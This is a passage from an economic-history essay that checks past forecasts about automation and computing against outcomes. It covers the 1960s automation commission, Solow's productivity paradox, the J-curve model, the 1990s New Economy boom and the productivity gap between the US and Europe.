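According to Bell's 1965 review in The New York Review of Books, the Labor Department had studied 36 large industries and expected 16 to make no use of computers over the next decade and six to use them only in offices. The review also cited a federal survey of ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees, which found that computers had displaced 1,628 people in three years and that at most 2% of those, about 30 people, lost their jobs. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because government was expanding and the count leaves out clerks the agencies would otherwise have hired. Bell also wasn't a neutral reviewer, since he was on the Commission at the time.

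The Commission rejected complacency as well as alarm. It wanted the government to reduce unemployment to 3.5% or below by the start of 1967. For people a boom would not help, it proposed 500,000 public service jobs at an initial cost of about $2 billion. It also recommended two years of free education beyond high school, a national computer system for matching workers with vacancies, and help for families who moved away from declining areas. Finally, it asked Congress to study a minimum income allowance. The memorandum's signers had also wanted incomes that did not depend on jobs, but the Commission made its request because of existing poverty, not because it expected a future without work.

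Its members disagreed about the tone. Reuther and four others thought the report lacked urgency, while two business members thought it gave technology too little credit.

### Checking the forecasts

The alarmists' central prediction failed quickly. Unemployment fell from 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014), and it averaged 3.5% in 1969. The table compares some of the Commission's forecasts, which ran to 1975, with later figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

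| | Commission's projection for 1975 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in total employment since 1964 | 26% | about 24% |
| Professional and technical workers' share of jobs | 14.9% | about 15% |
| Government employees | 14.75 million | about 14.7 million |
| Factory jobs added since 1964 | 2.5 million | about 1 million |
| Unemployment rate | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |

These forecasts were good, except that the one for factory jobs was wrong and the one for unemployment was far off. The 3% unemployment rate was an assumption about how well governments would manage demand, and 1975 was a year of deep recession. Employment still came close to the projection because many more people, especially women, were looking for work than the Commission had expected.

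No unemployment figure could have proved the Commission wrong, because it had declared in advance that public policy would be to blame for any future rise in unemployment. Productivity data provide a better test. If machines had been replacing workers unusually fast in the 1970s, output per hour should have risen rapidly. Instead, US labour productivity growth fell from nearly 3% a year between 1947 and 1973 to about half that rate over the next two decades, even as computers spread.

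Nobody in this debate predicted the slowdown. The Commission thought that productivity growth might speed up moderately in the long run. In his letter, Simon forecast average family income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which implies growth of about 3.5% a year. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes a review in which Heilbroner extended the series to $224,000 after a century and doubted that people could want so much. Simon answered that people would think of ways to spend it. By Census figures, average family income in 2006 was roughly $12,000 in 1966 prices, less than half of Simon's forecast.

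### Why the Commission did better

The alarmists generalized from impressive machines to the whole economy. The Commission relied mostly on measurements of total output and the size of the affected industries, considered which inventions were close enough to matter, and limited its forecast to ten years. Simon's mistake about machines was at least as large as any in the memorandum, but his forecast about jobs held up because he considered what machines could do separately from what would happen to total employment.

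Timing also helped the Commission, which saw unemployment fall while it was drafting its report, whereas the memorandum's signers wrote after a decade of stubbornly high unemployment. The Vietnam War then raised spending and drew young men into the army, so the very low unemployment of the late 1960s is not a clean test of anyone's theory. Bell partly answered this objection in a November 1965 letter to The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that West Germany, France, Japan and several other countries had enjoyed full employment for ten years without a war.

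### Farms, mines and print shops

The alarmists were right that new machinery was ruining some people's livelihoods, and the Commission documented this more thoroughly than they did. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, as output per hour on farms rose 5.7% a year and farm output only 1.4%. Cotton pickers and harvesters displaced these workers but attracted far less attention than computers. Many of the displaced were Black workers from the rural South, who reached the cities just as semi-skilled factory jobs were becoming scarce. In 1964 unemployment among nonwhite workers was 9.8%, about twice the white rate.

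Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, partly because of machines and partly because customers were switching to oil and gas. Either way, miners who lost their jobs in Appalachian towns with no other employer were left without local work. Ben Seligman, another signer of the memorandum, complained in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that even strong growth was creating no jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The 1965 figures contradict him on the unskilled as a group, but his complaint could still hold for a 50-year-old miner, because the new jobs were usually somewhere else.

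Other losses came later than the alarmists expected. In 1965 Bell thought that computerised typesetting threatened an entire printing craft, but the *New York Times* kept setting pages on Linotype machines until 1978. Automatic switching eventually eliminated most telephone operators' jobs. US factory employment did not peak until 1979, at about 19.5 million. By 2010 it had fallen to about 11.5 million, partly because of foreign competition.

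### Horses and new kinds of work

The economist Wassily Leontief reviewed the Commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 and thought it had avoided the hardest question. He imagined a commission on the employment of horses meeting in 1907. It would have seen decades of growth in the number of working horses and in the oats each one ate, and it would have projected that both would keep growing. The horse population peaked at about 20 million around 1910. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over the work, and no amount of government spending could have kept the horses employed.

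Leontief was concerned with who receives the income. Comparative advantage may guarantee that people still have useful work, but not that it pays enough to live on, which is close to what Wiener had meant by slave labour. The Commission's arithmetic would not predict such a change, because it extrapolated from a period in which machines still needed people for most tasks. Its success is good evidence about the machines of the 1960s, but it can't show what would happen with machines that could do nearly everything.

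People differed from horses partly because they moved into work that had not existed before. David Autor and co-authors (2024) traced job titles through eight decades of US census records. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports their estimate that about 60% of employment in 2018, and 74% among professionals, was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The Commission's staff could project how many professionals the country would employ in 1975, but a list of 1966 occupations could not include many of the jobs people would do two generations later.

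The 60% figure does not mean that 60% of workers lost an old job and found a new one, because a new title can describe a slightly changed old job, and the people who filled new jobs were often not those who had lost old ones. The pace at which new work appeared is also uncertain. Esposito and Zhang report, from Autor's data, that titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of work in 2000, whereas Lin (2011), using different job lists, put new work at 4.4% that year.

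New jobs also tended to appear at new firms. According to Esposito and Zhang, US firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, while existing firms as a group lost nearly a million. A union leader watching established employers would have seen jobs disappearing even though total employment was growing.

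## Computers and the productivity paradox, 1973 to 1995

Measured US productivity growth stayed low for more than twenty years after 1973, even though businesses were buying computers in enormous numbers. Economists called this the productivity paradox.

### What computing's promoters expected

In a June 1975 *BusinessWeek* report on the office of the future, George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, predicted a revolution within twenty years. In 1995, he said, he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk, call up files and mail at the press of a button, and perhaps not want much printed paper. Pake was right about the equipment but too early about the paper, which offices used in growing quantities through the 1990s. He described the tools but did not estimate how much more work a clerk or manager would get through with them.

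Falling computer prices were another source of enthusiasm. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, quotes a 1980 *Forbes* claim that if carmakers had matched the computer industry, a Rolls-Royce would cost $2.50 and run two million miles on a gallon. He calls the claim slightly exaggerated. By the price indexes in Triplett (1998), *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, a given amount of mainframe computing cost about 370 times as much in 1958 as in 1982. But cheaper computers raise output only if people do something useful with them, and the price of computing is a poor guide to whether they do.

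The promise for factories was "programmable automation", meaning machines that software could switch from one task to another. Stephen Cohen and John Zysman of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Manufacturing Matters* (1987) that it had already revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage. They added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because any such break would depend on how well firms used the technology.

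These forecasts predicted the spread of computers well. According to The New York Review of Books, about 40% of businesses in one sample invested in computers in 1977, and more than 80% did so by the 1990s. Computers' share of real spending on business equipment rose from near zero in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. In current dollars, the share was only about half that, because the real figure values computing power at constant prices and so grows much faster than what firms spent.

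### The slowdown and Solow's remark

US labour productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.9%. After 1973 the rates were 1.1% and 0.2%, according to the official figures that Triplett used in 1998. Later revisions raised post-1973 labour productivity growth to about half the pre-1973 rate, but a large slowdown remained. Most other industrialised countries had one too.

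Robert Solow's famous remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, his July 1987 review of Cohen and Zysman's book for *The New York Times Book Review* (Solow, 1987). He agreed with them that the United States could not pay for its imports of manufactured goods by selling services, but he criticized their refusal to look for the technological revolution in the productivity figures. He called it a cop-out and suggested that they, like everyone else, were embarrassed that an apparent revolution had coincided with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan.

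In context, Solow was complaining about a forecast that nobody could check. He did not say that computers were useless, and he offered no theory of the slowdown. His readers later supplied theories, but they often failed to separate the question of why computers added so little to growth from the question of why productivity growth from all sources fell so far after 1973. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, insisted that the slowdown was a problem but "not a computer problem". Several of the theories explain the small contribution from computers but not the wider slowdown.

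### Four explanations from 1993

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, reviewed the early research, much of which was discouraging. One study of 60 business units found that computers and related equipment added roughly nothing to output. Another estimated that manufacturers got back about 80 cents for each extra dollar spent on the technology. He sorted the possible explanations for these results into four groups: statisticians were measuring output badly, benefits took time to arrive, firms were using computers to take profits from each other, or managers were wasting the money.

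Brynjolfsson favoured mismeasurement as an explanation and thought it might account for most of the gap between expectations and results. If a shirt maker uses computers to offer more colours and sizes, its customers are better off, but its cost per shirt may rise and its measured productivity may fall. Cash machines could lower banks' measured productivity, because customers who used them wrote fewer cheques. Firms had also put most of their computers in industries where output was hardest to measure. Griliches calculated that more than 70% of private computer investment went to trade, finance, property and other services.

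These errors were real, but they could explain a slowdown only if they grew. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth a year both before and after 1973, the fall would be just as large. Griliches's hard-to-measure industries did expand, from an average of about half of private output in 1947–69 to about 60% in 1969–90. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, calculates that this shift lowered measured labour productivity growth by 0.13 points, less than 12% of the slowdown. He and Moses Abramovitz also tested an extreme case, in which official price indexes overstated inflation heavily and only in those industries, and it explained 12% of the slowdown. Triplett adds that a growing error should have built up gradually, whereas the slowdown was abrupt.

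David thought the flood of new products was a more plausible source of mismeasurement. Statisticians are slow to add new goods to their price indexes, so they miss the early period when prices fall fastest. Assuming that stores carried half of what manufacturers launched, he estimated that new products rose from about 9% of an average supermarket's stock in 1975 to 46% in 1992. Triplett was sceptical because the number of products in a typical store had quadrupled between 1948 and 1972 but only doubled in the next 22 years. David replied that stores also replace old products, so the total can grow slowly while turnover speeds up. He is right about the arithmetic, but supermarket stock is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy. Bad measurement probably hid some of what computers contributed, but it does not come close to explaining the slowdown.

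The second explanation, delay, has held up better at the level of the firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 1991 that computers' strongest effects on firms' organisation took two or three years to appear. *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth* covers 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and finds that computers contributed to output growth even over a single year. In the published version, *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt report that the contribution was up to five times greater over five to seven years. That is what one would expect if firms have to retrain people and change procedures before they benefit fully from computers. However, well-run firms may also buy more computers, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

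A delay of a few years inside each firm cannot explain two decades of slow growth or a sudden fall in 1973, when computers were still a very small part of the economy. Some economists argued that the cost of learning to use the new equipment caused the slowdown. Oliner and Sichel call this view controversial and cite research that casts doubt on whether the costs were large enough.

Many economists considered the paradox settled once productivity growth picked up after 1995. In 2014, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues challenged that view for manufacturing in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*. They found little sign of faster productivity growth in computer-intensive industries after the late 1990s. Where output per hour did grow faster, output fell and employment fell even more quickly. A forecast that computers would eventually raise output in these industries would not have come true.

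The third explanation, redistribution, holds that computers raised profits for the firms that bought them without raising the country's total output. A trader who gets market news a minute early, for example, can profit at the expense of slower traders without adding to output. If so, studies of individual firms should find large gains from computers, while studies of the whole economy should find none. Early firm studies often found no gains, which counted against this explanation. Later ones were more favourable to computers, but they do not refute it, because a firm that takes customers from a rival also looks more productive.

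Evidence on whole industries is more useful here, but it is mixed. Triplett reports Kevin Stiroh's finding that TFP growth fell on average in computer-using industries as their stock of computers grew. Redistribution or bad measurement of services could cause that. But Donald Siegel and Griliches found that within manufacturing in the 1980s, TFP grew faster in the industries that invested more in computers. Redistribution surely happened in finance and marketing, but nobody has shown that it offset most of the gains.

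Many anecdotes supported the view that computers were mismanaged. Triplett mentions a failed computer project at the US tax authority that cost more than $3 billion, and a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion. In a study of 138 medical-supply wholesalers, the heaviest computer users performed either very well or very badly, so computers seem to have helped some managers and confused others.

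David and Wright describe a subtler kind of waste. In the 1970s, firms could buy computers designed for one job, such as word processing. The personal computer replaced most of these in the 1980s because it was more flexible, but its general-purpose software did little to change how groups of people worked together. Many firms used their new machines largely as terminals for the old mainframe, which resembled the way factories had bolted electric motors onto existing shafts. David and Wright add that nobody had a basis for calling the firms' choice a mistake. The positive average returns in later firm studies also make it hard to believe managers were wasting most of the money.

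### Too small a share to matter yet

In 1994 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel gave a simpler answer to the first puzzle: computers were everywhere, but they were worth little compared with everything else firms owned. They later said there had been no puzzle, just unrealistic expectations.

Oliner and Sichel multiplied the growth of the computer stock by computers' share of income, the growth-accounting method set out earlier. According to Triplett's tables, computers contributed 0.09 percentage points a year to output growth in 1970–79 and 0.21 points in 1980–92, when output was growing 2.27% a year. Oliner and Sichel then examined how these estimates might be wrong. If computers earned much higher returns than other equipment, the contribution rose to 0.3 or 0.4 points. Adding software and the staff who worked with computers gave 0.40 points for 1987–93. Even with these changes, computers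 were not a major source of growth.

The calculation for the early 1990s in their 2000 paper shows why. The stock of computer hardware was growing about 17% a year, but it earned only 1.4% of income, so it contributed 0.17 × 1.4, or about 0.24 points. (Their 1994 paper had a lower income share, partly because it valued the computer stock differently.)

Brynjolfsson had made a rougher estimate in 1993. Information technology was worth about 10% of a year's national output. If it returned 20% a year, it made output 2% higher than it would otherwise have been. That gain had taken about thirty years, so it added an average of about 0.06 points to annual growth, too little to detect among all the other influences on the economy. He also forecast that, at current growth rates, the effect should become noticeable in national output in the near future if computers were productive. This was one of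 the better forecasts of the period, since growth picked up within about three years, although "near future" was imprecise.

Some published figures make computers look far more important than this because they measure computers' share of a smaller total. David and Wright, drawing on estimates by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, report that in 1979 computer equipment supplied 0.56% of the services that businesses got from their equipment, and the wider category of office, accounting and computing machinery supplied 1.5%. They give a figure of 13.8% for 1990 without specifying which category it covers, but David's 2000 calculation of the growth rate works only if it covers computer equipment alone.

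| Computers as a share of | Year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services from business equipment | 1979 | 0.56% |
| Services from business equipment | 1990 | 13.8% |
| Services from all capital (Jorgenson and Stiroh) | 1993 | 1.8% |
| Value of the capital stock (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) | 1993 | 2.0% |
| Income (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) | 1993 | 0.9% |

The 13.8% figure leaves out buildings and land, which make up much of a country's capital. It is also measured in real terms, so a computer that is twice as powerful for the same price counts for more. It is a reasonable measure of how far firms had computerised their equipment, but the 0.9% figure is the right one for forecasting growth.

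The small share convincingly explains why computers had not raised growth by much. As Triplett and David both point out, it does not explain the collapse of TFP growth, and Oliner and Sichel did not claim that it did. Even if computers had contributed nothing, something else must have lowered annual TFP growth by 1.7 percentage points after 1973.

### The dynamo as a forecast

Paul David proposed in 1989, and again in a widely read 1990 article, that computers were repeating the history of the electric dynamo. American factories had seen no visible surge in productivity until about four decades after the first central power station opened. He suggested that computers in the late 1980s were about as far along as factory electricity had been around 1900.

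This was an explanation of the paradox, but many people read it as a forecast. It did imply that slow productivity growth would probably not last, and that the largest gains would come late, after roughly half of the potential users had adopted the technology and reorganised around it. In early 2000 David still described himself as a cautious optimist. He thought a strong recovery might well come if firms and governments attended to training and organisation, but said that no market mechanism guaranteed it.

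The analogy did not specify how large the gains would be or when they would arrive. Estimating a date required choosing when the computer age began. Forty years from the first commercial computers, in the early 1950s, leads to the early 1990s. Forty years from the microprocessor of 1971, which David used as a starting point when he compared prices, leads to 2011. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, so the analogy looks very good if the count starts with commercial computers, but about fifteen years too slow if it starts with the microprocessor.

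David supported the comparison with two nearly equal growth rates. Between 1899 and 1914, the share of factory power supplied by motors driving individual tools and machines grew 26.2% a year. Between 1979 and 1997, computers' share of equipment services grew 26.4% a year. But the computer data ended in 1992, and David extrapolated the last five years. From 1979 to 1992, the share rose from 0.56% to 18.4%, or about 31% a year. The two technologies spread at broadly similar speeds, but the near-exact match depends on the extrapolation.

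Triplett thought the analogy between computers and electricity was misleading because their prices behaved so differently. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, and the price of electricity never fell at anything like that rate. He argued that factories with working water wheels kept them for decades because electricity was not cheap enough to make them obsolete, whereas computers quickly replaced mechanical calculators. In his view, the valuable uses of computers therefore came first, and each further fall in price added less valuable ones. If he was right, there may be no large productivity surge to come.

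In reply, David compared electricity with computer services, including software, whose price fell only 7.9% a year in 1987–93. The price of electricity fell 7.0% a year over 1899–1948. But by David's own figures, it fell just 1.3% a year in 1892–1902, a similarly early stage, so Triplett's argument about prices is more convincing. David's stronger point is that cheap machines do not make it easier to reorganise a company, and reorganisation is what delayed the gains from electricity.

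David and Wright warned in 1999 against turning past lags into a timetable. They also wrote that close statistical matches between two episodes are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common cause. They argued that the future path of computing depended on business decisions, public policies and expectations that did not exist yet, so nobody could predict it from the earlier curve for electric motors.

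### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson formally modeled the idea of delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), partly with AI in mind. Much of the complementary investment in a new technology, such as training and new procedures, is intangible, and national accounts often record it as a running cost instead of an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build up these assets and too high later, when the assets produce output but are not counted as inputs.

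A simplified version of the algebra holds labour and ordinary capital fixed. What firms really produce is measured output plus their uncounted investment, and the stock of past intangible investment earns a return. It follows that:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − (increase in uncounted investment ÷ output) + (rate of return × increase in the intangible stock ÷ output)

Suppose a company produces 100 units a year. For three years it moves 5% of its staff from production to writing software and redesigning procedures. That work is worth five units a year, and each year's work raises output by one unit in every later year.

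| Year | Measured output | Uncounted investment | True output | Measured TFP growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 | −5.0% |
| 2 | 96 | 5 | 101 | +1.1% |
| 3 | 97 | 5 | 102 | +1.0% |
| 4 | 103 | 0 | 103 | +6.2% |

Official statistics would show a slump in year 1 and a boom in year 4, even though true TFP is constant throughout. The three extra units at the end are the 20% return on the 15 units the company has invested. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

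Brynjolfsson had described the mechanism in words in 1993. He noted that firms counted software and training as costs in the year they bought them, and that while spending kept rising, the costs of each larger round of spending would hide the benefits of the previous round.

The three economists used stock prices to estimate the size of the effect. If investors value a company at much more than the cost of its computers and other recorded assets, the difference may be intangible capital. After adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that US TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. But even if the entire gap had opened between 1973 and 1995, it would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, less than half of the slowdown. The estimate also relies on investors knowing what a firm's software and procedures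 are worth, which is doubtful in some years.

A more serious difficulty is that a J-curve can be made to fit any productivity figure. Its defenders can credit strong growth to the technology and attribute weak growth to firms still investing in it. For example, Michael Kiley assumed in a 1999 model, which Oliner and Sichel discuss, that installing new computers disrupts a firm's normal work. He calculated that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s and would add about half a percentage point a year once the investment boom ended, but he had no date for its end. Oliner and Sichel objected that his model required the cost of support, training and upkeep to drop sharply at that point, although mature computer systems still need a great deal of attention.

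The J-curve becomes a usable forecast when the forecaster states in advance how much intangible investment is under way and by what year measured growth should exceed its old rate. Someone who defended computers in 1987 by saying "wait" would have seemed right ten years later, but that defence set no date, so another thirty years of bad figures could not have disproved it.

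## The "New Economy" boom and the slowdown after 2004

US productivity growth doubled after 1995, while economists were still arguing about why computers had done so little for productivity. Output per hour in nonfarm business (roughly the private economy without farms) grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.5% a year again from 2005 to 2019. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) describes the 1995–2004 speedup as the only burst of fast growth since the slowdown of the 1970s. Journalists and officials called it the "New Economy", and many expected it to last.

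### What the optimists expected

*Business Week* made the best-timed prediction. Its cover of 9 October 1995 read "Productivity to the Rescue", less than three months before productivity growth began to accelerate. Even Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist and the best-known sceptic of the boom, credited the magazine with remarkable prescience in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000).

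Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, also saw the change early. In July 1996 he told Congress that the country was living through "one of those rare, perhaps once-in-a-century events", in testimony that David quotes. Several of his colleagues wanted to raise interest rates that year to head off inflation. Greenspan resisted, partly because he suspected the official productivity figures were too low. Inflation stayed low, and later data showed productivity had begun to accelerate.

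Greenspan gave two different forecasts in early 2000. In January, in *Technology and the economy*, Greenspan (2000) imagined looking back from 2010 and seeing a once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation, another speculative bubble, or some of each. On 6 March, in *The revolution in information technology*, Greenspan (2000) was more confident. Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations had grown 3.5% a year since 1995, firms were still finding profitable high-tech investments, and he saw "nothing to suggest that these opportunities will peter out any time soon". The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index peaked four days later, and business spending on computers and communication equipment fell in 2001.

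Greenspan also expected trade between businesses to move online, and mentioned the car industry's plans to buy parts that way. The big carmakers had sold their joint purchasing site, Covisint, by 2004. But productivity kept growing quickly for four years after his March speech. The best answer to his January question is therefore "some of each", since he was wrong about the investment boom but roughly right about productivity in the short run.

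*Wired* magazine made a much larger claim in July 1997. In "The Long Boom", Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden wrote that the world had entered a period of growth that could "eventually double the world's economy every dozen years" (quoted in Leonard 1998, *Do computers boost productivity?*). Doubling in 12 years takes growth of about 6% a year. Their later book gave a range of 4% to 6%, with rising wages and no inflation, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom*. Doubling every dozen years would have more than quadrupled world output over the 25 years of prosperity promised on the magazine's cover. Output actually grew by a factor of between two and two and a half, depending on how currencies are compared.

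The essay's technology forecasts were much better than its economics. *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022) checked its predictions on the 25th anniversary. Schwartz and Leyden expected a chip with a billion transistors around 2010, and Intel reached that number in 2005. They wrongly expected electric cars to bring the end of oil in 2008 and Britain to join the euro. Dunn thinks the most accurate part is a list of ten things that could spoil the boom, which included a new cold war between the United States and China, an epidemic and technology that failed to help productivity. That is a little generous, because the list gave no probabilities, so Schwartz and Leyden could claim some credit whether or not the boom happened.

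### What the sceptics expected

The most quoted forecast on the other side is the economist Paul Krugman's. Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". The column appeared in a technology magazine, *The Red Herring*, and contained several other forecasts that are easier to check:

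| Krugman's forecast, June 1998 | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Productivity will "drop sharply" in 1998 | Output per hour grew about 3% |
| Inflation will probably exceed 3% in 1999 | Consumer prices rose 2.2% |
| Internet growth will slow drastically | It did not |
| "Information economy" will sound silly in ten years | It did not |
| A raw-material crunch within 20 years | Oil and food prices soared in 2007–08 |

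Krugman's reasoning was better than his forecasts. He had reread *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. By Krugman's count, about a third had happened, nearly all of them in information processing. Kahn had foreseen home computers and pocket phones, but he had also expected undersea cities, cleaning robots and a 30-hour working week. Krugman concluded that fast progress in one part of the economy could coincide with disappointing progress overall, and he estimated that information technology accounted for no more than 3% or 4% of employment.

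Krugman later retracted his doubts about the productivity boom, writing "I was wrong, OK?" (quoted in Econlib, 2014). About 25 years after the original column, he partly took the retraction back. He wrote that he had been wrong about the internet petering out, but that 25-year growth rates of labour productivity and TFP showed no great boom, so the data supported the sceptics. That is fair as a judgement of the whole period, but it doesn't make the 1998 forecast right. Krugman had named 2005 as the date when everyone would see how little had happened, and productivity growth over the ten years to 2005 was the best since the 1960s.

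In a March 1998 essay in The New York Review of Books, the journalist Jeff Madrick pointed out that the economy had grown only 2.2% a year since its 1990 peak, more slowly than in the 1970s and 1980s. He told Leonard that computers might be holding productivity growth down. He reasoned that they made it cheap to offer many varieties of a product, and customers then demanded constant novelty, which required designers and marketers whose work computers could not speed up much. Output per hour grew about 3% a year for the next six years, which is hard to reconcile with his theory.

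### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise national productivity in two ways. Computer makers can become more efficient, which raises measured productivity even if buyers do nothing useful with the machines. Buyers can also get more done because each worker has more computing equipment. A forecaster needs to know how much each effect contributed, because gains in making computers come from a tiny industry and depend on how fast chips improve.

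A very small industry can noticeably raise overall productivity growth if its own productivity grows fast enough. According to Gordon's figures, which Oliner and Sichel report, output per hour in computer manufacturing grew 25.1% a year in 1972–95. The industry made up 0.9% of business output, so it contributed 0.23 percentage points to annual productivity growth. In 1995–99, its output per hour grew 35.1% a year and its share of output was 1.5%, which raised its contribution by 0.3 points, to 0.53.

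Oliner and Sichel estimated efficiency from prices. If chip prices collapse while chip makers' costs stay level, the makers must be getting more efficient or they would go out of business. Weak demand could also have lowered prices, so they looked at Intel's profit margin. It rose from 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, which suggests that the efficiency gains were real, although they admit that one company is thin evidence.

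Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh did a similar analysis in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), using a broader definition of output that includes the services of houses and consumer durables. Bosworth and Triplett compared the two sets of results and found them closely compatible. The table shows both sets along with Gordon's. All figures are percentage points of annual growth in output per hour.

| | Oliner and Sichel | Jorgenson and Stiroh | Gordon |
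| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periods compared | 1991–95, 1996–99 | 1990–95, 1995–98 | 1972–95, 1995–99 |
| Total acceleration | about 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| More capital per hour | almost 0.5 (information technology only) | 0.5 (all capital) | 0.33 (computers only) |
| More efficient production of information technology | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Business cycle | not separated | not separated | 0.54 |
| Everything else | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | 0.19 |

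The three studies largely agree on computer production but differ on how much of the acceleration was cyclical. When demand surges, firms work their existing staff harder before they hire, so output per hour rises for a while. Gordon estimated from earlier booms that hours respond to only about three quarters of any extra output, so he treated 0.54 percentage points of the acceleration as temporary, which Jorgenson and Stiroh thought was too much.

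Gordon's conclusion depended heavily on this deduction. After making it, he found almost all of the lasting improvement in durable manufacturing, which includes computers and made up 12% of the economy. In the other 88%, where firms used most of the computers, trend growth in output per hour had risen by only 0.05 percentage points after small corrections for price measurement and workers' education. The extra computers alone should have added more than that, so TFP growth in those industries had apparently fallen.

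Gordon also explained why the internet might disappoint. People's time is limited, so much of their browsing replaced television or a trip to the library. Established booksellers built websites to defend their sales against Amazon, but this only shifted sales between sellers without adding to the total. Office workers traded shares and shopped on their employers' time. He concluded that the greatest benefits of computers were probably a decade or more in the past.

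If much of the boom had been cyclical, productivity growth should have fallen back in the 2001 recession. Instead, output per hour grew more than 3% a year between 2000 and 2004. This is fairly strong evidence that Gordon's deduction was too large, and computers' greatest benefits were evidently not all in the past. The timing also fits poorly with the simplest version of the opposing account, because productivity grew fastest after firms had cut back on new computers. Firms may have been benefiting from reorganisation they had paid for in the late 1990s, as the J-curve would imply. They were also under pressure to restore profits and hired very few people, and the national figures fit either explanation.

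### Shops and warehouses

Industry data can distinguish between some of these explanations. In a 2002 paper, Stiroh compared 61 industries according to how heavily they used information technology before the boom. Heavy users did considerably better than other industries, which should not have happened if the acceleration had come from general good times. The two industries that produced information technology and the 26 that used it most accounted for virtually all of the national acceleration, and the other 33 made no net contribution.

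Measuring computer use before the boom helped avoid confusing cause and effect, because prosperous industries buy more computers. The result reversed Stiroh's own less favourable finding for earlier decades. It does not prove that computers caused the gains, since heavy users may also have had better managers or tougher competition.

The most important users were wholesalers and retailers. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, reported in 2001 that six of 59 industries accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration in productivity growth, and that wholesale and retail trade contributed the most. Robert Solow chaired the study's academic advisory panel. Much of the retail gain came from Walmart, which ran very large stores, tracked its stock electronically and forced competitors to copy its methods. But McKinsey attributed at least half of Walmart's advantage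 to management practices that had little to do with computers.

In a 2006 paper, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan tracked individual American shops through the 1990s. They found that virtually all of the growth in retail labour productivity came from more productive new shops, many of them branches of national chains, replacing less productive ones that closed, while existing shops barely improved. Retail therefore resembles manufacturing during electrification, when newcomers could build efficient factories but owners of old mills had little reason to replace them. Much of the gain also came at the expense of independent shopkeepers and their employees, whom the New Economy forecasts hardly mentioned.

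Forecasters in the 1990s wrote mostly about internet companies. Greenspan was a partial exception, because in speeches in 2000 he described how data links between checkout counters and factories let firms keep less spare stock and fewer spare workers. His account fits the big retailers fairly well, which had begun working this way before most people had heard of the internet.

### The same computers in Europe

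European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices, yet European productivity growth slowed. In *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer (2008) compared output per hour across whole economies. Between 1973–95 and 1995–2006, annual growth in output per hour rose from 1.2% to 2.3% in the United States but fell from 2.4% to 1.5% in the 15 countries that then made up the European Union. Europe invested somewhat less in information technology, but the largest difference was in services such as retail, wholesale and finance, where American productivity growth rose sharply.

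In January 2000, Greenspan argued that new technology is profitable mainly because it saves labour, so the same computer earns its owner less where dismissing workers is expensive. He presented this as an argument about labour law but added that American culture also accepted such dismissals more readily.

In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared American-owned workplaces in Britain with those owned by other foreign multinationals, which faced the same laws, customers and land prices. The American-owned workplaces got more output from their information technology, especially in the industries behind the boom in the United States. When an American multinational took over a British workplace, the workplace's computers became more productive, an effect not found in takeovers by other multinationals. A survey of managers suggested that the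 advantage came from stricter practices in hiring, promoting, rewarding and dismissing staff.

This counts against a purely legal explanation, although labour law could matter more in France and Germany, where it was stricter than in Britain. Either way, a forecaster who knew in 1995 exactly how far computer prices would fall could not have predicted European productivity from that, just as knowing the future price of electricity would not have been enough to predict productivity between the wars.

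### Why the boom ended

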